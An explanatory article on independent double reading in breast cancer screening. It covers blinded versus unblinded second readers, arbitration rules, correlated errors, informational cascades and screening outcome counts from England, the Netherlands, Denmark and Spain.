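# Independent double reading in radiology and other human second-opinion systems

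## What a second reading is and how its results are counted

Double reading means that two people judge the same medical image, one after the other. Breast cancer screening uses it on a large scale. Healthy women have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every two or three years, and a specialist searches the images for signs of cancer. Nearly all the images are normal, but a few show a cancer, sometimes only faintly, so many programmes have a second specialist look as well. Other institutions have similar checks, such as when a hospital asks a second pathologist to look at a biopsy or a bank requires a second employee to approve a payment.

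How much a second judgement adds depends a good deal on whether the second person knows the first verdict and on what happens when the two disagree. Breast screening is a good place to study both because programmes can record each reader's verdict separately and later find out which women had cancer.

### One mammogram, from first reader to diagnosis

When a woman attends breast screening in England, a mammographer takes two views of each breast, one from above and one from the side. Her images go into a batch from about 40 women, and both readers normally go through the batch in the same order, according to *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time*, a summary from NIHR, the British public funder of health research.

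The first reader is a radiologist, a specially trained radiographer or a breast clinician. NHS England's *Breast screening* guidance (2024) requires each reader to report at least 5,000 cases a year. This reader looks at the images, compares them with the woman's earlier mammograms where the service has them, and enters an opinion in a national database, the National Breast Screening System (NBSS). Either she can go back to ordinary screening or she should return for further tests. Only the latter is a recall. (British services also use the phrase "routine recall" for the next ordinary invitation, which is confusingly the opposite outcome.)

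The second reader then judges the same images. If neither reader wants to recall the woman, she normally receives a negative result. If both do, she usually goes to an assessment clinic. If only one does, the reading is discordant. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) analysed the records of 1.1 million women in England and found that the two readers disagreed about roughly 3.4% of them.

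In England, cases on which the two readers disagree go to arbitration. Of the 46 centres in the trial that supplied those records, 13 left the decision to a third reader and 33 to a group of two or more. Some centres also arbitrated cases that both readers wanted to recall, to reduce the number of recalls. In the Scottish service studied in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023), the arbiter sees both earlier assessments.

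*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) describes a Dutch region that skipped arbitration and recalled every woman whose two readers disagreed. Her general practitioner referred her to a hospital breast unit, which learned what kind of abnormality the readers had seen and how suspicious they thought it was. The unit was not told whether the readers had disagreed, so a disagreement could not make its doctors take the case less seriously.

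From here the two countries' procedures look similar. Clinic staff examine the woman, may take more X-rays or do an ultrasound scan, and take a tissue sample if the finding still looks suspicious. A pathologist then examines the tissue to determine whether there is a cancer. Most recalled women do not have cancer.

### Blinded and unblinded reading

In blinded reading, unlike unblinded reading, the second reader cannot see the first reader's verdict before recording their own. The distinction applies only to the second reader, because no other verdict exists when the first reader works. The worry is that a later reader will repeat an earlier reader's mistake because they know that reader's conclusion. M. J. Smith coined the term "alliterative error" for this in a 1967 monograph on errors in radiology.

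In England, the first reader chooses whether the second reading is blinded. If it is, the breast screening software, NBSS, shows only the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion. But the second reader can change this setting during their own session. NHS England acknowledges that supporting paperwork may also reveal the first opinion, because the software does not fully support paperless reporting. Cooper and colleagues thought that readers would rarely look through the notes, given how fast they have to work.

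Blinding was also less common in their data, which cover screening from December 2012 to November 2014. The second reader was blinded for 34.2% of the women. Of the 43 centres in the analysis, 14 read blinded, 23 read unblinded and 6 did both.

The Scottish arrangement is looser, because the second reader starts out blinded but may choose to look up the first reader's opinion and name. De Vries and colleagues could not tell from the records who had looked. Generally, "blinded" in such a database means that the software hid the first reader's opinion, and it is weaker evidence that the second reader did not know it.

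Most writers use "independent" for a reader who forms an opinion without knowing the other's, but Coolen and colleagues use it to mean non-blinded reading. Practice in the days of film did not always fit either meaning clearly. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm and colleagues, 2009), the second readers tried not to see the first opinion before deciding, but full blinding would have been too complex to organise. Duijm and colleagues expected digital mammography to make full blinding possible and to record both scores automatically.

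### Three rules for combining two verdicts

An institution can combine two readers' yes-or-no verdicts in three obvious ways. It can recall a woman if either reader says to, recall her only if both do, or send the case to arbitration when they disagree.

The differences are easier to see in an invented cohort of 10,000 women, 90 of whom have a cancer that is either found at this screen or causes symptoms before the next one. Both readers recall the same 150 women, of whom 56 have cancer. Each reader also recalls 150 women whom the other would not recall, and 8 women in each of these two groups have cancer. Neither reader recalls the remaining 9,550 women, 18 of whom have cancer. To keep the sums simple, assume that the clinic finds every cancer in the women it sees, and that every cancer in the women the programme does not recall causes symptoms before the next screen.

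The programme recalls 450 women and finds 72 cancers under the "either" rule, and recalls 150 women and finds 56 cancers under the "both" rule. With arbitration, the totals must fall between these, because the arbiter decides only the 300 discordant cases. If the arbiter recalls 100 of those women, including 13 of the 16 with cancer, the programme recalls 250 women in total and finds 69 cancers.

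| Rule | Women recalled | Cancers found | Interval cancers | Recall rate | Cancer detection rate (per 1,000) | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 300 | 64 | 26 | 3.0% | 6.4 | 71.1% | 97.6% | 21.3% |
| Recall if either reader says so | 450 | 72 | 18 | 4.5% | 7.2 | 80.0% | 96.2% | 16.0% |
| Recall only if both do | 150 | 56 | 34 | 1.5% | 5.6 | 62.2% | 99.1% | 37.3% |
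| Arbitrate when they differ | 250 | 69 | 21 | 2.5% | 6.9 | 76.7% | 98.2% | 27.6% |

The arbiter never sees the 18 cancers that neither reader marked, so even a perfect arbiter would miss them. NHS England likewise states in its guidance that arbitration can remove unnecessary recalls but cannot raise the sensitivity of the reading. Arbitration can keep most of the extra cancers the second reader finds while avoiding most of the extra false alarms. In this cohort, it finds 5 more cancers than the first reader alone and causes 55 fewer false alarms, though that result depends entirely on the skill assigned to the invented arbiter. If a centre also arbitrates the cases that both readers agreed to recall, it can end up with fewer recalls than under the "both" rule, but also fewer cancers found.

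### The outcome measures

In the "either" row, the programme calls back 450 of the 10,000 women screened, so the recall rate is 4.5%. Screening finds 72 cancers, which gives a cancer detection rate of 7.2 per 1,000 women screened. Another 18 are interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, screen-detected and interval, that screening found, here 72 of 90, or 80%.

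Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the programme did not recall. It recalled 378 of the 9,910 such women, so its specificity is 96.2%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of recalled women who turn out to have cancer, here 72 of 450, or 16%.

Because cancer is so rare among screened women, a large difference in false alarms changes specificity only slightly. Switching from the "either" rule to the "both" rule cuts false alarms from 378 to 94 but raises specificity only from 96.2% to 99.1%. The difference is much easier to see in recall rate and PPV.

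Coolen and colleagues followed 99,013 screens in a Dutch programme that used the "either" rule. The programme recalled 3,562 women (3.6%) and found 704 cancers (7.1 per 1,000), and 162 interval cancers followed. Sensitivity was 81% and PPV was 19.8%. These totals include 22 women whom a supervising radiologist recalled after a mammographer raised a concern that both readers had passed over.

The detection rate depends partly on how many of the women screened have cancer, so it can fall even as sensitivity rises. Suppose the 10,000 women come back for their next round. The earlier screen has already removed many slow-growing cancers, so there are now only 60 to find, and the programme finds 51. The detection rate has dropped from 7.2 to 5.1 per 1,000, while sensitivity has risen from 80% to 85%. Anyone who looked only at the detection rate would conclude that the readers had got worse. A similar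 effect appears in the English data, where the odds of a screen-detected cancer were about 1.7 times as high at a woman's first screen as at a later one, and rose with age.

The detection rate can also overstate the benefit of a second reader. In the earlier example, the first reader alone finds 64 cancers, and 26 interval cancers occur. If a second reader finds 8 more tumours, all growing too slowly to have caused symptoms before the next screen, the detection rate rises to 7.2, as in the table. But all 26 interval cancers still occur, so sensitivity rises only from 71.1% to 73.5% (72 of 98). Some such slow-growing tumours would never have harmed the woman, and finding them is called overdiagnosis. Coolen and colleagues raise this possibility about the additional cancers in their study. The number of interval cancers is therefore a better test of whether a second reader catches cancers that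 would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next screen.

Sensitivity takes years to measure, and it depends on the length of follow-up, since a longer gap between screens leaves more time for cancers to appear. The accuracy studies behind the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) counted interval cancers over one, two or three years, which is one reason the guideline panel lowered its confidence in the pooled figure.

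Not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake. The UK National Screening Committee estimates in *The use of AI for mammographic image analysis in breast cancer screening* that programmes miss 15–35% of the cancers present, some through error and some because the cancer is not visible on the image. To separate the two, Rosselli del Turco, Hendriks and colleagues (2006) advise in the *European guidelines for quality assurance in breast cancer screening and diagnosis* that a panel of at least three radiologists look at the old mammogram again, at first without the later images that show the tumour. The panel then classifies the mammogram as showing nothing abnormal, minimal signs, or a clear abnormality that a reader should have recalled. Under the guidelines, the last group should make up no more than 20% of interval cancers. Sometimes readers recall a woman, the clinic clears her, and she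 then develops an interval cancer. In such cases the reading was arguably right and the assessment wrong, and Cooper and colleagues counted these women as true positives.

### Catching misses, removing false alarms, deterring abuse

A second check can serve different purposes, and the best rule for one may be a poor rule for another. To catch misses, an institution should act on either person's alarm. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service* puts the gain from double reading without arbitration at about 10% more cancers detected, along with more recalls. To remove false alarms, an institution should act only when both people agree, or send alarms to an arbiter. English services with high recall rates do the latter when they arbitrate even the cases on which both readers agree.

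Pathology uses both. A second pathologist examines the same slides, sometimes before the report goes to the treating doctor and sometimes afterwards, for instance when the patient moves to another hospital. The second pathologist may find a cancer that the first missed, or reject a diagnosis that would have led to needless surgery. The slides often come with the first report, in which case the second reading is unblinded.

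The usual second-opinion system in finance is the four-eyes principle, which requires at least two people to approve a decision or transaction. One employee enters a payment and another releases it. This applies the "both" rule to payments instead of recalls, so a single refusal stops the payment. The second employee normally sees the first employee's entry, because that is what they are approving. A blinded second employee would have to work out the payee and amount from the invoice.

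The four-eyes principle is also meant to deter abuse. An employee who expects a colleague to check a payment may never attempt fraud. This success is hard to count, because the second employee finds almost nothing both when deterrence works and when they approve everything unread.

Expecting a check may also change how people do honest work, and not necessarily for the better. Coolen and colleagues caution that their first readers might have read differently without the safety net of a second reader. A first reader's results in a double-reading programme therefore only approximate what single reading would achieve.

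### What guidelines require

De Vries and colleagues note that double reading is the norm in Europe, while in the United States one reader usually decides. Double reading is mandatory in the English programme.

Cooper and colleagues report that earlier European guidance recommended blinding and that the later edition recommends it only for research. The radiology chapter of the 2006 guidelines is less explicit than that suggests. In it, Rosselli del Turco and colleagues wrote that double reading "should be carried out independently", without the word "blinded". They made double reading mandatory in decentralised programmes. In centralised programmes, they recommended it for the first screening round and until the programme could fully assess its radiologists' performance.

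When the European Commission's panel returned to double reading in 2019, its question covered readings that were "independent or dependent, blinded or not". The panel otherwise mentioned blinding only in its research priorities, as a way to get better evidence on double against single reading. The recommendation in force in July 2026, in the Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, "suggests" double reading over single reading, with consensus or arbitration for discordant readings, and does not mention blinding. It is conditional, and the panel rates the certainty of the evidence as moderate. In 2019 the panel did not make a strong recommendation because only one of the studies it considered used digital mammography.

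The same guidelines now cover artificial intelligence (AI). The panel suggests that programmes not replace double reading with a single reader supported by AI, and that they prefer double reading with AI support to double reading without it. Both suggestions are conditional and rest on evidence of very low certainty.

NHS England lets each service decide whether to hide the first reader's opinion from the second. Its guidance says that "some" consider blind reading the best method, and cites Dutch evidence that it raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. That evidence comes from a programme that recalled women if either reader recommended it, whereas England sends disagreements to arbitration.

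## What probability theory predicts for a second reader

Simple probability helps show what a service could gain or lose by blinding its second readers. A second reader can detect an additional cancer only if the first reader missed it, so the gain from a second reading depends on how often the two readers miss the same cancers.

### When both readers miss the same cancer

Under the "either" rule, a programme misses a cancer only if both readers miss it. Give each reader a score of 1 for a miss and 0 for a find. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both miss, so the average of that product is the share of cancers that both miss. By definition, the covariance of the scores is this average minus the product of the two readers' own miss rates, m₁ and m₂. Rearranging gives

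share that both miss = m₁ × m₂ + covariance of their misses

The covariance is zero if the misses are independent, which leaves only the product, and positive if the readers tend to miss the same cancers. For two readers with the same miss rate m, it equals ρ × m × (1 − m), where ρ is the correlation between their misses. This correlation is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both readers miss exactly the same cancers.

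Suppose each reader has a sensitivity of 80%, and so misses 20% of cancers. If their misses are independent, both readers miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cancers, and the pair finds 96%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the covariance adds 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 8%, so both readers miss 12% and the pair finds 88%. This correlation halves the second reader's contribution, from 16 percentage points to 8. In general, if the correlation is ρ, the second reader contributes 16 × (1 − ρ) percentage points.

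Real pairs of readers are far from independent. *Modeling Radiologists’ Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading* (Gommers, Abbey and colleagues, 2024) reports the average sensitivity of single readers and of pairs in three countries. It counts a pair's reading as positive if either reader's was. The last two columns below apply the formula to the paper's figures.

| Country | One reader | Pair, observed | Pair, if misses were independent | Implied correlation |
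|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 63.0% | 70.3% | 86.3% | 0.69 |
| England | 78.2% | 83.0% | 95.2% | 0.72 |
| Norway | 70.2% | 81.6% | 91.1% | 0.46 |

These correlations are rough because the calculation treats every reader as average. They also reflect several causes. Some interval cancers were not visible on the screening image, so every reader misses them. Some second readers may have copied the first reader's verdict, and Gommers and colleagues had no information on which readers were blinded to it.

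Under the "either" rule, correlated errors reduce the harm a second reader does as well as the benefit, because the readers' false alarms overlap too. In Sweden, one reader wrongly flagged 3.5% of the women without cancer and a pair flagged 5.0%. If their errors had been independent, the pair would have flagged 6.9%.

### Why blinded readers still err together

Two readers who never see each other's verdicts can still make correlated mistakes. Software engineers once hoped that programs written separately would fail independently. For critical systems such as flight control, several teams would write the same program, and the finished programs would vote on each output. If the programs failed independently, the chance of a majority failing at once would be tiny.

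Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this calculation is usually too optimistic. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programs drawn at random, with no contact between their authors, both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². To get the overall chance of a joint failure, average θ² over all the inputs the programs will meet:

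average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is what independence predicts. The second is the covariance from the previous formula. Here it comes entirely from differences in difficulty, so it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

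The same reasoning applies to readers, with cancers in place of inputs. In a hypothetical set of 300 cancers, 200 are obvious and 100 are faint. Readers never miss an obvious one, but each misses 60% of the faint ones, so each reader's sensitivity is 80%, as before. The first reader misses 60 faint cancers, and the second, fully blinded, misses 60% of those. Together they miss 36 of the 300, or 12%, the same result as for a correlation of 0.5. A third blinded reader would raise combined sensitivity from 88% to only 92.8%.

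A low error rate does not solve the problem if the errors are concentrated on certain inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, programs fail on only 2 inputs in 10,000, but most of those failures fall on a small share of inputs. A majority vote would then need seventeen programs to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if the programs failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee chose the difficulty figures for illustration because they had no measurements.

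Adding readers can make a majority vote worse. If 60% of readers would miss a particular cancer, a single reader has a 40% chance of finding it, but a large panel voting by majority will almost certainly miss it. Under the "either" rule, adding readers doesn't lower the chance of finding the cancer.

Gommers and colleagues fitted a closely related model to about 3.2 million screening examinations. They gave each reader a fixed tendency to recall and each case a random difficulty, added the two, and converted the sum into a probability of recall. Unlike Eckhardt and Lee, they could therefore allow some readers to be better than others. Predicted and observed sensitivities for individual readers had correlations of at least 0.969. The correlations were lower, between 0.53 and 0.73, for how often particular pairs disagreed about cancers, which they attributed to the small number of cancers per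 pair.

Their model assumes that a case that is harder for one reader is harder for every reader, so it cannot represent two people with opposite blind spots. If one reader tended to miss faint masses and the other tiny calcium deposits, their misses could overlap less than the difficulty model predicts, or even less than they would by chance. Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which combining people with AI models helped because they made different errors. That study used only written cases, so it is weak evidence about mammograms.

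### What copying takes away

Blinding cannot make a faint cancer easier to see. What it can prevent is copying, which is a separate source of joint misses.

Suppose the second reader can see the first reader's verdict and, when it is "normal", copies it with probability c without forming a judgement. Otherwise they read as if blinded. If both readers have 80% sensitivity and their misses are independent apart from this copying, the first reader misses 20 of every 100 cancers. A blinded second reader would find 16 of those 20. A second reader who sees the first verdict would find 16 × (1 − c), which is 12 if they copy a quarter of "normal" verdicts and none if they copy them all.

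Copying and shared difficulty compound each other. If difficulty alone has already cut the second reader's contribution from 16 points to 8, copying half the time cuts it to 4. This assumes that readers copy equally often on easy and hard cases. The loss may well be larger, because a colleague's "normal" may persuade a reader looking at a faint shadow, while a reader who sees something obvious has little reason to defer. The relevant value of c is therefore the one for cancers the first reader missed. Overall agreement between the readers is very weak evidence of that value, because nearly all mammograms are normal and two blinded readers would agree on most of them anyway.

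A copied "recall" changes nothing under the "either" rule, since the first reader's recall was already enough. Under arbitration, it turns a discordant reading into an agreed one, so in most English centres the arbiter can't reject it. Gommers and colleagues note that in Sweden and Norway agreed recalls also go to a consensus meeting, so a copied recall is still checked there.

The invented cohort of 10,000 women also shows how the two kinds of copying combine. Each reader, when blinded, recalls 150 women whom the other would not, and 8 of each 150 have cancer. Suppose the arbiter treats both groups alike and recalls 50 women from each, including on average 6.5 of the 8 with cancer. Now suppose the second reader copies some share of all the first reader's verdicts.

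| Rule | No copying | Half the verdicts copied | All verdicts copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall if either reader says so | 450 recalled, 72 cancers | 375 recalled, 68 cancers | 300 recalled, 64 cancers |
| Arbitrate when they differ | 250 recalled, 69 cancers | 275 recalled, 66.5 cancers | 300 recalled, 64 cancers |

Under the "either" rule, when the second reader copies half the time, the recall rate falls and PPV rises from 16.0% to 18.1%. This looks almost like an improvement, because the 4 cancers missed as a result show up only later, as interval cancers. Under arbitration, copying makes the programme recall more women and find fewer cancers, even though discordant readings fall from 300 to 150 and the readers seem to agree more. If the second reader copies everything, both rules give the same result as a single reading by the first reader.

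How often second readers really copy is an empirical matter, on which programmes with and without blinding provide some evidence.

### The case for showing the first verdict

A serious argument for showing the second reader the first reader's verdict is that hiding it discards evidence about whether the woman has cancer. An ideal reasoner who gets extra evidence without effort cannot make worse decisions on average, because they could always ignore it.

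A worked example shows the force of this. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer. The first reader recalls 80% of the women with cancer and 4% of those without. The second reader's own look at the image can turn out in three ways:

- a clear sign, which appears in 50% of women with cancer and 1% of women without
- a doubtful sign, which appears in 30% and 3%
- nothing, in the remaining 20% and 96%

The second reader recalls a woman whenever her chance of cancer is at least 3%. They start from odds of 1 to 99 and, following Bayes' rule, multiply by how much more common each piece of evidence is in women with cancer than in women without it. A doubtful sign multiplies the odds by 10 and a first verdict of "recall" by 20, while a first verdict of "normal" divides them by almost 5. These calculations assume that the two readers' errors are independent, to keep the sums simple.

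| What the second reader sees | Chance of cancer, first verdict hidden | If the first reader recalled | If the first reader said "normal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sign | 33.6% | 91.0% | 9.5% |
| Doubtful sign | 9.2% | 66.9% | 2.1% |
| Nothing | 0.2% | 4.0% | 0.04% |

Without seeing the first verdict, this reader recalls a woman for a clear or a doubtful sign, which catches 80 cancers and causes 396 false alarms. When the reader can see the first verdict, they also recall a woman in whom they see nothing if the first reader recalled her, but they no longer recall a woman with a doubtful sign if the first reader did not recall her. This catches 90 cancers and causes 491 false alarms. By the reader's own 3% standard, the 10 extra cancers justify the 95 extra false alarms, so showing the second reader the first verdict would clearly be right if the second reader's decision were final.

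But a double-reading programme uses both readers' verdicts. Suppose it recalls a case directly when both readers flag it, and sends disagreements to an arbiter who is as accurate as they are and whose errors are independent of theirs.

| Arrangement | Cancers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader decides alone, blinded | 80 | 396 |
| Second reader decides alone, knowing the first verdict | 90 | 491 |
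| Two verdicts with arbitration, second reader blinded | 90 | 46 |
| Two verdicts with arbitration, second reader knows the first verdict | 88 | 400 |

The better-informed second reader has made the programme much worse, because their "recall" no longer means that they saw anything themselves. They agree with every recall the first reader makes, so the programme counts the first reader's evidence twice, and 380 women whom only the first reader had wrongly suspected now bypass the arbiter. A woman whom both readers recall now has a 17% chance of cancer, the same as for the first reader's recall on its own, compared with 80% in the blinded arrangement.

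An ideal reasoner who understood the voting rule would vote only on what they saw in the image, as if they had not seen the first verdict, and leave the programme to combine the votes. So the Bayesian argument supports showing the first verdict to whoever makes the final decision, but only after each reader has recorded a separate opinion. The argument also assumes that people weigh a colleague's verdict correctly. When some cases are hard for everyone, the first verdict carries less new information than in the example, and a reader who ignores this will defer to it too much.

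Economists have studied the same problem in longer chains of decisions. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) considered people who decide one after another and can see the earlier choices. It is rational for each person to follow the others, because the earlier choices may reflect useful information. But each person then copies the others instead of using their own information, and Banerjee showed that the result is inefficient for the group. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) used the term "informational cascade" for the point at which it is best to copy the previous person whatever one's own information suggests. The second reader in the example is in a cascade whenever the first reader says "recall". After "normal", the second reader still does some independent checking, because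 a clear sign leads to a recall.

A cascade, in which reviewers copy earlier verdicts regardless of their own evidence, can begin early and last. Suppose reviewers answer a yes-or-no question in turn, each with private evidence that is right 70% of the time, and follow their own evidence when it and the earlier verdicts balance out. Once one answer leads by two votes, every later reviewer copies it. The chance that the group settles on the wrong answer is 0.3² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 16%, no matter how many more reviewers are added. A majority vote of eleven blinded reviewers with independent evidence would be wrong about 8% of the time.

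In their review *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) stress that observing other people's choices can combine information efficiently as well as block learning. The damage depends on how much of each person's private evidence their choice reveals, and a bare "recall" or "normal" reveals very little.

### How many independent opinions a group is worth

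When reviewers give numerical scores and someone averages them, there is a simple way to express how much their shared errors cost. Suppose k reviewers' scores are equally noisy, and the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is ρ. The random error in the average, measured as a variance, is then (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k times that of one reviewer. For independent reviewers the factor would be 1 divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent reviewers:

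k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Five reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7, independent reviewers. Each additional reviewer helps less, and at this correlation even a thousand would be equivalent to slightly less than two independent ones. The formula applies to averaged scores; calculating the sensitivity of a pair under the "either" rule requires the joint-miss formula. The error correlation ρ also matters for language models that review each other's work, and experimenters have measured it there too.

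Metz and Shen (1992), in *Gains in Accuracy from Replicated Readings of Diagnostic Images*, developed a fuller model for radiology. They split the variation in readers' judgements into differences among cases, differences among readers, and differences between repeated readings by the same person. Averaging one person's repeated scores reduces only the differences between that person's readings, while averaging several people's scores also reduces the differences among readers. The model's predictions hold exactly for equally good readers with normally distributed scores, but Metz and Shen found similar gains in simulations and in the confidence ratings of five radiologists reading mammograms.

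Part of the benefit of a second reader may come simply from having the image read again. *Observer variation and the performance accuracy gained by averaging ratings of abnormality* compares repeat readings with readings by different people, using 529 chest X-ray cases that six readers each rated six times. Averaging one reader's six ratings improved accuracy by 25%, measured by how well the ratings separated abnormal films from normal ones. Averaging one rating from each of six readers improved it by 34%, and averaging all 36 ratings improved it by 48%. Using six different readers therefore helped more than repeating one reader's ratings, but the repeats achieved almost three quarters of the same gain.

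### Pooling real verdicts

Researchers can also combine verdicts that doctors gave separately and see how a hypothetical group would have done. The doctors cannot copy each other, so the results show what pooling can achieve when it is fully blinded.

*Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) combined the judgments of 101 American radiologists who had read a test set of 182 mammograms. On average, a single radiologist recalled 76.2% of the women with cancer and 33.6% of those without. The researchers drew random groups of radiologists and recalled a woman if enough members voted to. They set the threshold for recall using half the mammograms and tested it on the other half. Groups of five found 86.1% of cancers with about as many false alarms as one radiologist. With a stricter threshold, groups of five recalled only 22.6% of women without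 cancer and found about as many cancers as one radiologist. The gains levelled off at around nine readers.

These are large improvements, but five independent readers with the same average accuracy would have done better. Deciding by simple majority, they would have found 91% of the cancers with a false-alarm rate of 21%, and both figures are better than those of the real groups. The test also differed greatly from ordinary screening. These radiologists raised false alarms at roughly seven to ten times the rate of the European readers in Gommers and colleagues' data.

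Pooling also helps outside radiology. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019), individual doctors and medical students diagnosed 62.5% of online cases correctly. Combining two people's separate lists of possible diagnoses added 12.5 percentage points, and groups of nine reached 85.6%.

A group does not always beat its best member. *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2016) examined when it does, using mammography readings and dermatologists' diagnoses of skin lesions. The study combined verdicts either by majority or by following the most confident doctor. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses*, the group beat its best member only when its members were similarly accurate. For example, three independent reviewers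 who are each right 80% of the time reach 90% by majority. If one is right 90% of the time and the other two only 60%, the majority is right 79% of the time, which is worse than the best reviewer alone.

Under the "either" rule, pairing readers of similar sensitivity can lower a screening programme's overall sensitivity, because the programme has to use all its readers and two weak readers make a particularly bad pair. Suppose two readers each miss 10% of cancers and two each miss 30%, independently. If the two strong readers are paired together and the two weak readers are paired together, the pairs miss 1% and 9% of cancers, an average of 5%. If each strong reader is paired with a weak one, both pairs miss 3%. In simulations by Gommers and colleagues, matching readers by sensitivity instead of pairing them at random lowered the pairs' sensitivity from 68.0% to 64.7% in the Swedish data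 and from 85.4% to 81.2% in the English data.

Matching readers by their false-alarm rates worked better. It cut false alarms by 3–5% in the three countries and did not significantly change sensitivity, but Gommers and colleagues could not model the effect arbitration would then have. Brennan, Ganesan and colleagues (2019), in *Benefits of independent double reading in digital mammography*, likewise found that random pairing gives most of the benefit. Across 10,395 ways of pairing radiologists, double reading improved sensitivity, specificity and the share of correct verdicts by 0.05 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gains were 0.07 to 0.10 for the 20 best schemes and 0.03 to 0.06 for the 20 worst, whose gain in sensitivity was not statistically significant.

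Matching readers this way requires estimating each one's accuracy, which takes years when cancers are so rare. In separate work, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues found that people whose decisions resemble those of others tend to be more accurate, which may offer a shortcut. But the shortcut works only if people agree because each has recognised the right answer. In an unblinded programme, a second reader who copied all of the first reader's verdicts would appear to be among the most accurate.

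## Screening records: how many cancers the second reader adds

When a programme records both readers' verdicts, researchers can calculate what the second reader contributed. They compare the programme's actual results with those it would have had if it had recalled exactly the women the first reader flagged. British services already collect some of the necessary data. In its audit template, the Royal College of Radiologists tells them to record who read each cancer that only one reader flagged, so that they can work out both readers' hits and misses.

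The calculation is simple under the "either" rule, because the clinic examines every woman whom either reader flags. It is harder under arbitration, because some women whom the first reader wanted to recall are never examined there. If one of them has cancer, the first reader working alone would have caught it. Researchers can count these missed cancers only if they follow the women until the next screen.

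### Counts from four countries

The largest count comes from *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018), which used a year of routine records from 33 English centres that had taken part in a randomised trial of reading order. Of 805,206 women, the first reader wanted to recall 4.76%. At least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%, but arbitration cut this to 4.08%. Of the 7,055 cancers the programme found, the second reader alone had flagged 627 (8.89%).

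Compared with the first reader alone, two readers and an arbiter recalled 5,432 fewer women and found up to 627 more cancers, or one extra cancer for every 1,284 women screened. The European Commission's guideline panel put the average time for reading one digital mammogram at 33 to 48 seconds, so each extra cancer took roughly 12 to 17 hours of second reading, not counting arbitration.

The Dutch programme that Coolen and colleagues followed combined blinded reading with the "either" rule. The first reader's 2,928 recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses, and the second reader added 612 recalls and 82 diagnoses. These counts exclude 22 recalls that began with a mammographer. The recall rate rose from 3.0% to 3.6% and the detection rate from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000.

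The second reader therefore added about 7.5 recalls for each extra cancer, compared with 4.8 recalls per cancer for the first reader. The extra recalls were somewhat less burdensome, since 31% of them led to a biopsy, compared with 40% of the first reader's. English second readers were much less selective, flagging 11,562 women whom the first reader had passed, or about 18 for each extra cancer. The low English recall rate therefore depends on the arbiters.

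A Danish study by von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues (2018), *Screening mammography*, counted the cancers lost in arbitration as well as those gained from a second reader. It followed 54,808 women in the Copenhagen area for up to two years. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, discussed it if they disagreed, and brought in a third if necessary. The second reader found 46 cancers that the first had missed, but in discussion the radiologists dismissed 9 that the first had flagged, for a net gain of 37. Sensitivity rose from 65.6% for the first reader to 72.0% with double reading, and false alarms fell from 28.5 to 23.5 per 1,000 women. If English arbiters lost cancers in the same proportion, the net gain in England would be about 500 rather than 627.

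The fourth count, from Barcelona, is smaller. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* (2016), Posso, Carles and colleagues found that double reading detected 148 cancers in 28,636 women. The first reader alone would have detected 137 of them.

| Programme | Cancers, first reader alone | Cancers, two readers | Increase | Women screened per extra cancer | Recall rate, first reader alone | Recall rate, two readers |
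|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 6,428 | 7,055 | 9.8% | 1,284 | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| Netherlands | 616 | 698 | 13.3% | 1,207 | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| Denmark | 379 | 416 | 9.8% | 1,481 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| Spain | 137 | 148 | 8.0% | 2,603 | 4.6% | 4.8% |

The English increase is slightly too high, because the 6,428 leaves out any cancers that the first reader flagged and the arbiter dismissed. Even so, a second reader raises the number of cancers found by roughly a tenth in all four programmes, despite their different procedures.

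An older pooled estimate from the European Commission's panel is close to this. Across seven studies with 593,318 mammograms, double reading detected 8% more cancers than single reading (95% confidence interval 3% to 14%). Recalls also rose by 8%, though the confidence interval for recalls included no change. Most of the studies dated from the film era, and they did not include the English cohort, which is larger than all seven combined.

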